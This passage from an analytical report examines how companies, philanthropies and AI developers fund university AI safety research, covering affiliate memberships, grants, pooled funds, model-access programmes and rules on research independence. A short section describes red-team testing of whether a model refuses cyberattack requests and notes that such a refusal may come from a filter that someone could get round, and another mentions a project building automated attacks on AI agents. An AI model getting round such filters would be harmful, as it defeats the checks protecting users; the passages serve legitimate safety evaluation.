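Early access mattered less to Torc than having researchers work on its problem. In 2018, seven years before Torc joined, Kochenderfer and three colleagues published a paper applying adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars, so any truck company could have read about it. Some of the people who developed the method then connected it to a commercial planner for Torc and looked for crashes. A competitor can learn from the paper that the approach works, but it would have to repeat the work on its own planner to find that planner's faults.

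### Using the university's name

Any company can cite Stanford's papers, but a member can also publicise its membership of the centre. Torc, a member, names the centre under the heading "Independent Validation" in a public account of its safety case, the argument and evidence that its trucks are safe enough to drive. It says it works with the centre and other third parties because "industry self-assessment isn't enough".

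The 2026 truck study doesn't fit the label "independent" well. Torc helped pay for it, and three Torc employees co-wrote it. The Stanford researchers may have been rigorous, and they reported crashes that ordinary testing had missed. But a customer would probably expect an independent assessor to have no financial ties to Torc and to work without its employees. The study also tested methods for finding failures and didn't assess whether the truck as a whole was safe.

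### Why companies join and leave

UIDP tells companies that the most important question is whether a programme shares their aims, be they meeting students, becoming more visible or advancing research. It says companies also like to direct part of their fee to research that interests them and other members. Rights to inventions can determine which programme a company chooses.

The guide offers advice from experienced people, with no sample of companies and no figures for how many join for each reason. It identifies only four of its 17 named contributors as company employees, from Siemens, Dow, Ford and Eastman Chemical, so its account of what companies want comes largely from the universities that recruit them.

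Companies also emphasise access to people in their own announcements. When Torc joined Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in May 2026, it said it would gain access to "top-tier academic talent, including students, researchers, and faculty" (Torc, 2026). Clarifai, an AI company that joined the BAIR Commons, welcomed access to "some of the brightest minds in AI". Press releases are a poor guide to private motives, since a company is unlikely to announce that it joined for prestige, but these statements fit UIDP's view that access to students is a major attraction.

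There is less evidence about why companies leave. UIDP reports that members of a Cornell University food research programme became interested in different problems over time, so some companies may leave because the research no longer matches their needs. Exit interviews at AI safety centres would be more useful than general advice, especially if they covered members that had hoped for help with a particular product.

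### What Stanford's members do not get

Stanford's rule that members get no deliverables, work plan or rights to inventions also applied to Torc. Torc could encourage the researchers to study trucks, but its membership gave it no way to stop them from studying aircraft instead.

Membership makes more sense for a company that hasn't yet decided what research it needs. UIDP suggests using affiliate programmes for exploratory work before paying for a company-specific project. A truck maker could spend a year finding out which professor understands its problem and which students work on it well, then sponsor a project with them.

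## What do researchers, students and the university gain, and at what cost?

When a company pays $300,000 for top-tier membership in the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Stanford University takes 8 per cent ($24,000) as an infrastructure charge, and the other $276,000 goes to the programme. Penn's ASSET Center typically asks a company for $100,000 to support one doctoral student for a year. At that rate, the $276,000 would support slightly under three students for a year.

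| Stanford membership | Annual fee | After the 8 per cent charge | Doctoral students for a year at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | $46,000 | 0.5 |
| Associate | $150,000 | $138,000 | 1.4 |
| Strategic | $300,000 | $276,000 | 2.8 |

These figures are rough because a student may cost more or less at Stanford than at Penn. Penn's $100,000 is also the amount it quotes to companies, so it may include overheads as well as the student's stipend and tuition.

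The programme also has to pay its staff. The Stanford centre presumably receives $700,000 a year in fees, which leaves $644,000 after the infrastructure charge. If the programme has one part-time employee, UIDP's estimates of running costs suggest that the remaining money would support about five students. If it costs $250,000 to run, the minimum UIDP expects for a research-based programme, the remainder would support fewer than four. More of the fees would go to research if the centre pays some of its staff from other sources.

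Some programmes reserve part of the fee for research. A 2024 version of Stanford HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program* page listed a fee of $1 million a year, including a $550,000 "wallet" that each member could spend on research tokens. The other $450,000 had to cover the infrastructure charge, staff, events and any other institute activities. The safety centre's price list doesn't show a similar allocation, so a member can't tell how much of its fee pays for research.

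Researchers keep more of a membership fee than of a sponsored research contract, because a sponsor's payment has to cover the university's full indirect costs. If those costs added an illustrative 50 per cent to the cost of a project, a $300,000 contract would leave $200,000 for research, while a membership fee of the same amount would leave $276,000. The university still has to pay indirect costs such as heating, so it may be subsidising the affiliate programme. The University of California, San Diego, which contributed a case study to UIDP's guide, suggests that universities check for this when they design a programme.

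### Does membership lead to more funding?

UIDP says affiliate programmes rarely earn universities much directly and may not cover their costs in the early years. It argues that the larger return comes later, when companies already familiar with the university sponsor research, make gifts or form other partnerships.

UIDP supports this with examples. Members of MIT's Industrial Liaison Program account for about 40 per cent of the university's corporate gifts and single-sponsor research, though this may only reflect which companies choose to join. San Diego's engineering school says membership money helped it add a department, several research centres and an executive education programme. It also gives its corporate partners part of the credit for growth in research and faculty hiring, but does not quantify their contribution. Cornell's food programme lists follow-on gifts and sponsored research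 among its likely returns, also without amounts.

Two of the guide's three project leads also had an interest in the answer, because they worked at San Diego and the University of Washington, whose programmes are among the case studies. They know how these programmes work, but they would probably not have chosen a failed programme as an example.

Companies can sponsor research before they become members, as Intel did at Stanford. It was sponsoring work with the Reluplex researchers in 2017, before the safety centre existed, so its money can't have been a result of membership. Torc fits UIDP's account better, because its joint paper with Stanford came after it joined, but it may not have paid anything beyond its membership fee.

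A university could test the claim with records it already has. It could compare what each company spent on research there in the five years before and after joining, and make the same comparison for similar companies that considered joining but didn't. UIDP recommends counting "sidecar" projects, which members sponsor on top of their fees, but that count alone would not show how many of the projects would have happened anyway.

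### Philanthropy and federal money

At least one AI safety centre has received far more from philanthropy than Stanford's receives from memberships. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI at Berkeley in 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years. The renewal is worth about $2.4 million a year, as much as eight Strategic memberships and more than three times what the Stanford centre's members presumably pay.

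CHAI has had other donors, but their grants were much smaller. In December 2020 CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund gave another $247,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an outside charity, for its work with CHAI. EA Forum's wiki entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists the centre's philanthropic funding up to June 2022 as over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (slightly less than CHAI announced), and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. On these figures, Open Philanthropy provided about 95 per cent of the total.

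A centre with one large donor avoids the annual work of renewing memberships, but it would be in serious trouble if that donor lost interest. The 2021 grant was due to run until about the start of 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes plans for a workshop for about 250 people in June, so the centre was still active after that, but the announcement doesn't name its current funders.

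Open Philanthropy has also supported AI safety research at Berkeley outside CHAI. In May 2025 it recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is about $860,000 a year, more than the Stanford centre's three members would pay in total at the 2024 prices.

But universities compete with non-profits for this money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended funding. Three of the listed grants, worth $582,000 or less than 2 per cent of the total, were to go directly to the universities of Oxford, Cornell and Toronto, although a few other recipients, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab, were to receive their money through charities. CHAI isn't on the list, which covers most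 but not all of the recommendations.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The commitments are larger than Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2021 grants to CHAI combined. A university centre can't assume that growing philanthropic interest in AI safety will reach it, so it has a reason to look for company members.

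Cuts in US federal research funding would give some centres a stronger reason to seek industry money. CRAIG is particularly exposed because the NSF pays for its administration. Its 11 members bring in at most $550,000 a year in dues. If NSF support ended, administration would use almost half of that, even on UIDP's lowest estimate for running a research-based programme, and only the rest would be left for research.

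The Stanford centre lists the NSF and DARPA as sponsors but gives no amounts, so it is hard to estimate how many new members it would need to replace their funding. CHAI has relied much less on the government. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) described it as "supported by gifts from independent donors" and said it had held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022.

Company money may also be worth less to a university when federal money is scarce. UIDP says that exposure to companies' problems can improve researchers' chances of winning federal grants, but a centre gains little from this if the government is making few awards.

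### Flexible money, real systems and jobs

A membership fee isn't tied to a work plan, so a centre can use it for things that a research contract might not cover. The Stanford Computer Forum, for example, has used its income to support new professors, fellowships, seminars, poster sessions and students' travel to conferences. A few thousand dollars for travel lets a student present work to the people most likely to find its mistakes.

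CHAI's donors have paid for this kind of flexibility another way, through an outside charity called BERI. Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for BERI to hire contractors and part-time employees for CHAI. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and events, and might go on to hire research engineers or illustrators. Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years, again through BERI, for stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns. It presumably used BERI because hiring and spending through the university would have been slower or harder. Membership fees would not solve that problem, since they go through the university too.

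Companies can also give researchers better test cases. The Stanford Center for AI Safety says its members provide insight on "real-world use cases", and the truck study with Torc is an example. The simple driver model that academics often use fails within a few runs. The commercial planner in the study never crashed in ordinary simulation, so the researchers could test their methods on a system that rarely fails. They would have had trouble building such a planner themselves.

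Membership is less suited to sharing operating data, such as crash logs or records of near misses. Stanford's rule against sharing confidential information covers much of the data safety researchers most want. A company could publish a cleaned-up version or provide the data under a separate contract. Frontier developers could offer model access and computing credits, but few belong to these programmes.

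Students gain money, contacts and a clearer idea of where they might want to work. Amazon Web Services supports doctoral students at the ASSET Center, and Penn's students can take summer internships with companies. UIDP says programmes like these give students openings they might not have found otherwise. That is plausible for an undergraduate with no industry contacts, but less so for a Stanford doctoral student in AI, who probably hears from recruiters without the centre's help.

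Professors may get consulting work as well as research money. UIDP counts this as a benefit of a programme, but the professor receives the income and the centre may lose some of the professor's time. Consulting also gives the professor a personal financial tie to a company that is funding colleagues' research.

### The cost in time and the risk of losing members

UIDP recommends that a respected, tenured professor lead an affiliate programme, because junior professors need the time to publish. The leader has to recruit colleagues and make sure each does a minimum amount of work for the programme. UIDP also recommends at least one general meeting a year, quarterly contact with members and an advisory board that meets twice a year. Staff can book the rooms and send the invitations, but professors need to attend because companies are paying to meet them.

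The Stanford centre has three members and arranges at most two rounds of meetings a year for each, which should be manageable with about 20 professors. It will be harder if the same two or three professors attend every meeting because they work on the subjects companies ask about, and this problem would grow in a programme with 30 members. San Diego's engineering school has nine people running its corporate programme and still warns others to check whether they are "buried in events".

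None of the running-cost estimates includes the value of professors' time. Meeting with companies takes time away from research, teaching or supervision, although a conversation about a real failure could be more useful than the work it replaced. A centre would need to ask its professors which meetings had led to a project, a dataset or a job for a student, and which had wasted their time.

Membership income is also hard to plan around, because a Stanford membership lasts one year at a time and a doctorate often takes five years or more. Even if a company stays for the three years the centre asks for, a student who starts when it joins would probably not have finished when it leaves. At Penn the problem can arise sooner, because a company typically funds a student for only one year.

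A small membership makes this worse. If Torc and Accenture each pay the Stanford centre $300,000, losing either one would cut the programme's presumed fee income by about 43 per cent. Losing one of CRAIG's 11 members would cut its fee income by at most 17 per cent, and only if that member paid the full rate and all the others paid the lower one. UIDP's advice to recruit continuously therefore matters most for the programmes with the fewest members, which also have the least money to pay someone to recruit.

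The centre could protect students by keeping a reserve, or by funding short projects from fees and doctorates from longer grants. CHAI's five-year grants suited researcher training better because each lasted about as long as a doctorate. In the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, and four of the students completed their doctorates.

### Losing professors and students to companies

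Companies were hiring AI professors in large numbers before most AI safety centres existed. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) traced researchers' careers and found a growing flow from universities to industry, especially to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Companies tended to hire researchers whose work had a high impact, so a university may lose more than the number of departures suggests. The study also pointed to later declines in the research productivity of those who moved, but did not establish how much public-interest research suffers as a result.

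Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied whether students founded AI start-ups after graduating from universities that had lost professors to companies. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), they used LinkedIn profiles and the affiliations listed on academic papers to collect data on professors who left between 2004 and 2018. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that their data covered 3,000 graduates in science and engineering, 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI start-ups.

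Gofman and Jin found that professors' departures reduced both the number of start-ups and their early funding. Doctoral students were the most affected. The effect was largest when tenured professors left four to six years before the students graduated, roughly when many doctoral students would have been starting. This fits the idea that students lost years of teaching and supervision.

Strong demand for AI specialists could also explain the data, since companies may both hire professors and offer students salaries high enough to keep them from founding companies. A strong job market at graduation would not explain why professors' departures several years earlier mattered most. But demand for AI specialists has lasted for years at a time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the departures.

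The study is also only indirect evidence about AI safety centres, because it measured start-ups, and a centre may care more about whether its students become good safety researchers. *Measurement in AI Policy* lists students' job outcomes and the knowledge produced at the universities as subjects for further work, along with productivity at the companies that hired the professors. A professor who leaves to work on safety at a company might do more good there, even if the university's students are worse off.

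Neither study tested whether affiliate programmes make people more likely to leave. The programmes could have that effect, because they introduce companies to professors and students the companies might want to hire. They could also give a professor enough money and interesting problems to stay. To find out, a centre would have to compare how often professors and students who worked closely with members left with how often similar colleagues who didn't work with them left. People already thinking of leaving might seek out companies, so even this comparison could overstate the programmes' effect.

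Researchers who leave for industry may later return or keep a university post. Azalia Mirhoseini worked on the reliability of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before joining the Stanford faculty, and Marco Pavone works for both Stanford and Nvidia. Dual appointments like Pavone's let students keep their supervisor, though for fewer hours, and give them a contact inside a company. They also create a competing interest that the university has to manage.

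Students may go to companies even when a centre has no members to recruit them. Of the four CHAI students who finished their doctorates in the year to April 2023, Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Paria Rashidinejad became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a non-profit. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but a centre could publish the same information for every graduate and state whether a member company had hired or funded them.

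## How do frontier AI developers support academic safety research?

Of six large AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon), only Meta is on the member lists of CRAIG (as of November 2026) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (as of February). The others could belong to centres that don't name their members. For example, Penn's ASSET Center has no member list on its page for companies, so it is unclear whether Amazon Web Services, which supports doctoral students there, also pays the annual fee.

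Developers spend far more on universities outside affiliate programmes, though most of that money isn't for safety research. Meta presumably pays CRAIG $50,000 a year, whereas OpenAI has committed $50 million to a single consortium.

### Direct grants

A company that makes a direct grant can choose both the recipient and the subject. In October 2026 Meta (2026) announced $2 million for five US universities, along with use of its models and collaboration with its researchers. The average grant, $400,000, would pay for eight years of full CRAIG membership. One recipient is the medical college at Ohio State, the university that leads CRAIG. One project is a camera system that detects when an infant's breathing tube has come loose, and another adapts conversational AI to people with dementia. The projects could make patients safer, but they apply Meta's models to medicine and don't investigate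 the models' own dangers.

AWS's support for Penn is closer to safety research, because the students work on trustworthy AI, but Penn doesn't give the amount.

In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be made public even if they are negative or inconclusive. These terms protect a study once it has started, but a funder that dislikes the results can still decline to pay for the next one.

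Grants for other subjects can be much larger. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026), about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic and three other developers helped to finance.

### Pooled funds

The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has received a little over $10 million. The money came from philanthropic donors and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes two rounds of grants.

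In its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited particular researchers to develop tests of frontier models' capabilities and risks. The second round was an open competition. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. The average grant is roughly $450,000, at least six times a typical CRAIG award.

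Four of the 11 winners were universities. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents. The other winners included the research organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI. The Forum names universities but not departments, so professors at safety centres could be among the recipients.

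The fund has also paid for tests that researchers can run on many models. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a way to find out whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. SecureBio also won a grant in the second round.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over, so the developers' own association now manages a fund for research into the risks of their products. The call for the second round went out in late 2024, under Meridian, and the Forum announced the winners in December 2025, so it isn't clear which of them made the final choices. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Developers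 presumably can't reclaim what they have paid in, but they can decide not to refill the fund.

The UK government runs a larger funding pool, The Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for alignment research. The government's AI Security Institute created the project. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropies. Of the seven expert advisers listed on its website, five work at universities, one heads Redwood Research, and one is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind.

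OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money doesn't influence which projects are selected and only lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already vetted. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is plausible because the Institute had started selecting projects before the grant. Projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million and may also get computing power.

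### OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium

In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models to NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 institutions. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) lists Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Ohio State, a children's hospital and a public library among the founding partners. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, but OpenAI didn't say how it would divide the money.

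The consortium isn't specific to safety. OpenAI's examples mostly concern health, teaching and libraries, such as the transcription of rare texts at Oxford's Bodleian Library. Only one mentions alignment. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital mainly want to help patients get a diagnosis sooner, but they also want to align AI more closely with human values in medical decisions. Counting the $50 million as safety funding would therefore be a mistake, although some safety researchers may benefit from it.

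OpenAI provides the University of Michigan with research grants for professors, credits for OpenAI's models and money for computing, and the two will also run joint research projects, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. Michigan can buy the computing from any provider, so a professor could use the money to run another company's model and compare the results. The credits only pay for OpenAI's models, so they leave Michigan more exposed than the computing money does if the partnership ends.

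### Centres funded by one company

A company can also attach its name to a whole research centre. Stanford AI Lab has described a SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, whose aims include making human-driven vehicles safer and enabling self-driving cars. Toyota isn't a frontier developer, but a developer could use the same arrangement. A centre like this can plan its research around one company's data and problems. But it has no other sponsor to replace the money if that company leaves, and its researchers may find it awkward to publish a study of the sponsor's failures.

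### What model access lets a researcher test

Some safety research needs access to a model more than it needs money. For example, a researcher can test a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks by sending it several thousand requests for such help, worded in different ways, and counting how often it complies. The researcher does this through the model's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests and collect the answers. API credits, which work like prepaid use, cover the cost.

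However, the researcher sees only the final answer. A refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the request, and the difference matters if somebody finds a way round the filter. To tell which, the researcher needs either the developer to switch the filter off or access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter, examine its internal calculations and retrain it to see whether the safe behaviour survives.

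Meta publishes the weights of some models, and the Ohio State project it supports uses them to predict heart failure. A company can end API access much more easily than it can take back weights that researchers have downloaded. If it retires the version that a researcher tested through the API, nobody outside the company can repeat the study.

Researchers also need access early enough for outside tests to affect the decision to release a model. Testing a model that is already on sale can lead to a correction, but it comes too late for that decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the fund's grants to research on deployed versions of models, so they didn't cover pre-release tests.

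OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, and it sees more of a role for them in conceptual and theoretical work. The Alignment Project fits that division of labour, as its subjects include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. OpenAI argues that such work would become especially valuable if today's methods stop working on more capable systems. That may be right, but researchers can't use a theorem about future systems to check whether a model now on sale behaves as its developer claims.

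### Current terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies give researchers free or discounted use of their models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares the published terms of six of their programmes as of 19 September 2026. Some provide credits, and others provide user accounts ("seats").

| Programme | What researchers get | Stated duration | Who is responsible for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days | Not stated |
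| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated | Unclear |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days | Unclear: the lead researcher or not stated |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits for a project | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk access | Shared |

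Three of Anthropic's four programmes are for scientists who want to use AI in their own field. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the company started its AI for Science programme in May 2025 and in October 2026 highlighted 20 foundations, institutions and research groups it had brought into the programme.

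Safety researchers can sometimes get support through science programmes. WashU (2026) reports that AI for Science selected Ziqi Xu, a doctoral student at Washington University in St. Louis, for a project on when AI agents should act in a clinic and how they should handle uncertainty. Xu's credits last six months, although Lavinda found no duration in the programme's public terms. Six months may be enough for one study, but Xu would need new credits or other funding for a longer series of experiments.

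The selection criteria would suit other safety research less well. AI for Science focuses on biology and judges applicants on their contributions to science, the potential impact of their research and how much AI would speed it up. A proposal to look for dangerous behaviour in Claude could have a large impact, but Claude would be the subject of the research and might do little to speed it up.

### From the award to the first experiment

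An award doesn't guarantee that a researcher can use the model on campus. Lavinda calls this the "authorization gap". The study began with 15 schemes that offer researchers AI models or computing power and kept ten, including the six from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published terms were then coded in two separate passes, both with the help of AI models.

Across all ten programmes, the two passes turned up just three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, fewer than Lavinda had expected. Nine programmes had at least one explicit condition for applicants, so researchers could usually tell whether they were eligible.

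The terms were much vaguer about what happens after the award. Six programmes didn't say how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about how recipients used the model or what they achieved with it. In eight or nine of the ten, depending on the coding pass, the public terms didn't establish that a researcher could start the intended work without a further step by the university. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes possible and unclear cases. The two passes' results matched for only five of the ten programmes.

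Lavinda then followed one award at an unnamed US university, a workspace with 25 seats that the research team wanted to use with public or unrestricted scientific information. University policy required staff to contact the information technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether the planned use was allowed and how to get approval. The system created a ticket, but nobody had sent a substantive reply 18 days later, or by the time the study appeared.

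Lavinda led the team that was waiting for the answer, and one case isn't enough to tell how common such delays are. But it does show how an access programme could overstate its reach, since the developer could count 25 seats as awarded while the students still had no permission to use them. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that lead to use, and how long that takes.

A safety researcher could face a longer review than most scientists, because a university may have more questions about a plan to make a model write malicious software than about a request to use public chemistry data. An AI safety centre could agree a standard procedure with the university for this kind of work, so that each professor doesn't have to start again.

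### How independent is each route?

Independence depends on who chooses the projects and on how much damage one company could do by leaving.

| Route | Who chooses the projects | What one company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Membership at Stanford | Professors | Its next annual fee |
| Membership at CRAIG | Members vote | Its next annual fee |
| Direct grant | The company, or researchers within limits it sets | Later grants |
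| AI Safety Fund | The fund, after a review of proposals | Further contributions |
| The Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute's selection process | Further contributions |
| NextGenAI | OpenAI and the university | Later grants and credits |
| Free model access | Usually the developer | Renewals, credits and the model itself |

Because the basic membership fee is fixed and published, a company can't use it to reward a favourable project or penalise an unwelcome one. If Meta left CRAIG, the centre would still have most of its dues and could probably continue its research. But a professor who uses free credits to study one developer's model could lose the whole project if that developer didn't renew them.

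A shared funding pool protects researchers less when it has few members. OpenAI provides about a fifth of The Alignment Project's money, while Torc and Accenture presumably each provide about two-fifths of the Stanford safety centre's fees.

A fixed fee does not necessarily keep companies out of the choice of research. Cansu Canca told Northeastern University that CRAIG's arrangement removes any doubt about industry influence on the research or its objectivity. Her claim is more convincing for results than for topics, because the companies identify the problems and vote on the projects. CRAIG also judges proposals partly on their practical value to members. OpenAI gave The Alignment Project far more than Meta pays CRAIG, but says it plays no part in choosing which projects win.

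Membership can also help researchers get access to data and systems. CRAIG pairs each project with an industry adviser who can help obtain data. One of its projects for 2026–27, AgentFuzz, is developing automated attacks to find security weaknesses in AI agents. Meta could in principle provide systems to test, but CRAIG's published terms don't require it to.

A centre can use members' fees or public money to buy ordinary API access to a developer's model instead of asking for a favour. The developer then doesn't choose the researcher, though it still decides which models to sell and for how long. Researchers have more freedom with models whose weights are public.

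Universities can also distribute access themselves. The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute awards Claude credits through its own programme, so the university presumably chooses the recipients. Of the ten programmes Lavinda examined, this was the only one coded in both passes as having a clear path from the award to the intended use. The programme also stated how long the credits last and asked for or reported information on how recipients used them.

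## Who chooses the research and who controls the results?

A company that joins an affiliate programme at Stanford may suggest research topics, but the faculty choose them. At CRAIG, the member companies vote on which projects to fund. Penn's ASSET Center has an option in between, in which professors write short proposals and a company funds one it likes. Academics carry out the research in all three cases, but the programmes differ in who can stop a project before it starts and whether a company can delay the paper.

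### Stanford's rules and the reasons for them

Stanford University adopted its affiliate policy to protect its "academic integrity and independence". Its central rule is that faculty select the topics and the people, and direct the work. Without this rule, a company could come to treat its membership fee as payment for the studies it wanted.

Under Stanford University's working guidelines, an affiliate programme pools its income, and no company may direct its fee to a particular professor. If a truck maker and an insurer pay into the same account, neither can claim to be funding a particular doctoral student's work.

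Each programme also needs at least two active member companies and two active professors. Stanford calls these programmes "many-to-many". A programme with one company and one professor would be much like a research contract with lower overheads.

The ban on deliverables has a similar purpose. A company that could demand a report by March would largely control what a student did until then. Special rights to inventions would give one member a reason to keep results from its rivals in the same programme. If a company and a professor want to do a specific project together, the guidelines direct them to a sponsored research agreement.

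Programmes must make their results available to members and non-members "in an open and timely manner". A programme that puts results behind a password must also give the public access. The policy sets no specific deadline, so researchers have some freedom to decide what counts as timely. Professors who visit a member's site must give the same talk that all members get and may not take a consulting fee for it.

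Other rules protect students. A company can support a class, but it can't require students to deliver a prototype as if they worked for it, or to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers shouldn't sign a confidentiality agreement if colleagues without access to the secret data couldn't take a full part in the project. For example, a doctoral student whose project depended on a truck maker's crash logs would have to decline them if the company barred the rest of the group from seeing them.

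Every year the programme must also tell the university which of its professors have other ties to a member, such as consulting work, an advisory board seat, a licence or shares. A professor who owned shares in a member could gain by steering the pooled money towards research that helped the company, or away from research that embarrassed it. The guidelines make the director and the participating professors responsible for keeping their personal finances out of these decisions.

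This declaration goes to the university, and the policy doesn't require the programme to publish it, although the programme must publish its members' names. The declaration also covers only ties to members. Marco Pavone's job at Nvidia is public because the Stanford centre's prospectus mentions it, but Nvidia isn't a listed member of the centre, so this rule wouldn't require him to declare the job. Stanford's general rules on conflicts of interest may require it.

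### Paying more to request a topic

A member can give money beyond its fee and ask the programme to spend it on a particular research area or a named professor's work. The director decides how to use the money, and the results still go to everyone.

Stanford lets a company request that its additional money support a particular professor, but the rule against directing money to individual professors means the company can't require it. Say a truck maker adds $100,000 and asks that it support a professor who studies sensor failures. The director could agree, give the money to another laboratory that works on sensors, or spend it on something else within the programme. The company can only name areas and professors that the programme already lists on its website, so it can't use the money to open a new field.

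A director has good reasons to agree when a company offers extra money for research it wants. The research may be good, and a company that is refused may not offer extra money again. The director is also accountable for the programme's spending and would have to explain a fall in its income. The university would find it hard to notice if a director always agreed. Stanford University's list of what the annual renewal form must include covers the programme's income, fees, members, faculty ties and plans for sharing results, but not members' requests. A short public log of requests and decisions would show whether directors ever refuse.

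Stanford HAI seems to give companies more choice over the research tokens they can buy with part of their fee. It tells members they "may choose" to use these tokens for a research area or for the work of a named professor or laboratory. According to its 2022 brochure for companies, *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program*, tokens cost $85,000 each and could support projects that matched members' "priorities and corporate agendas".

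HAI says the director decides how to use additional funding, but it doesn't apply that condition to tokens. A member that picks a professor and pays with a token comes close to directing programme income to an individual, which the guidelines forbid. But HAI places its programme under the university's policies, so the director may be able to overrule a member's choice. It is unclear whether this has ever happened.

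### What "direct influence" can mean

The Stanford Center for AI Safety promises companies "direct influence on research direction" and lets top-tier members help define flagship projects. Whether this promise complies with the university's rules depends on how it is interpreted.

| What a company might expect | Do the rules allow it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It describes a problem and a professor decides to study it | Yes | Members may make suggestions |
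| It helps a professor frame a project, and the professor has the final say | Yes | Faculty still select the topic and method |
| It pays extra for a topic and the director agrees | Yes | The company made a request, not a condition |
| Its employee joins the research as a visiting scholar | Yes, within limits | The scholar can't pursue a project with a defined scope or deliverables for the employer |
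| It agrees a work plan with dates and deliverables | No | This is sponsored research |
| It picks the professor or student who does the work | No | Faculty choose the participants |
| It stops a study or holds back a paper | No | Faculty direct the research and must share results promptly |
| It gets the finished results before the public does | No | Members and non-members get them on the same terms |

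The study of truck failures with Torc is consistent with the permitted interpretations. Adaptive stress testing existed before Torc became a member, so the company probably had more influence over which vehicle the researchers tested than over how they tested it.

The word "define" is harder to judge. A professor and a company can discuss a project in detail without promising anything. But a professor who knows that a member paying $300,000 hopes for results by spring may treat spring as a deadline, even though no document mentions it. The rules can forbid a written commitment much more easily than an understanding between two people who expect to work together again.

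The top tier also includes "Named Research/Scholar Support". This is compatible with the rules if the director chooses the student and attaches the company's name to the funding, but not if the company chooses the student.

"Direct" is therefore inaccurate, because a company paying Stanford can influence research only through a professor, who is free to refuse. The first page of the prospectus refers companies to the university's policies, so a company that checks them before paying can learn this. An executive who reads only the list of benefits might expect something closer to a research contract.

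### How CRAIG's members choose projects

CRAIG chooses its research projects in an annual cycle. Academics and member companies first meet to identify gaps in what is known. Professors then propose projects, the companies select some and pay for them, and the professors do the research.

Professors could submit short proposals from 1 to 27 April 2026. The centre's leaders and members were to choose eight to ten finalists by 11 May, give them feedback and help each find a collaborator at another of the four universities. The finalists would give 20-minute presentations to the industry advisory board in early June, and the board would announce its decisions on 15 June. The proposal form included a question about how member companies could use the results. Reviewers also considered whether a project could produce "actionable insights" regularly during its first year.

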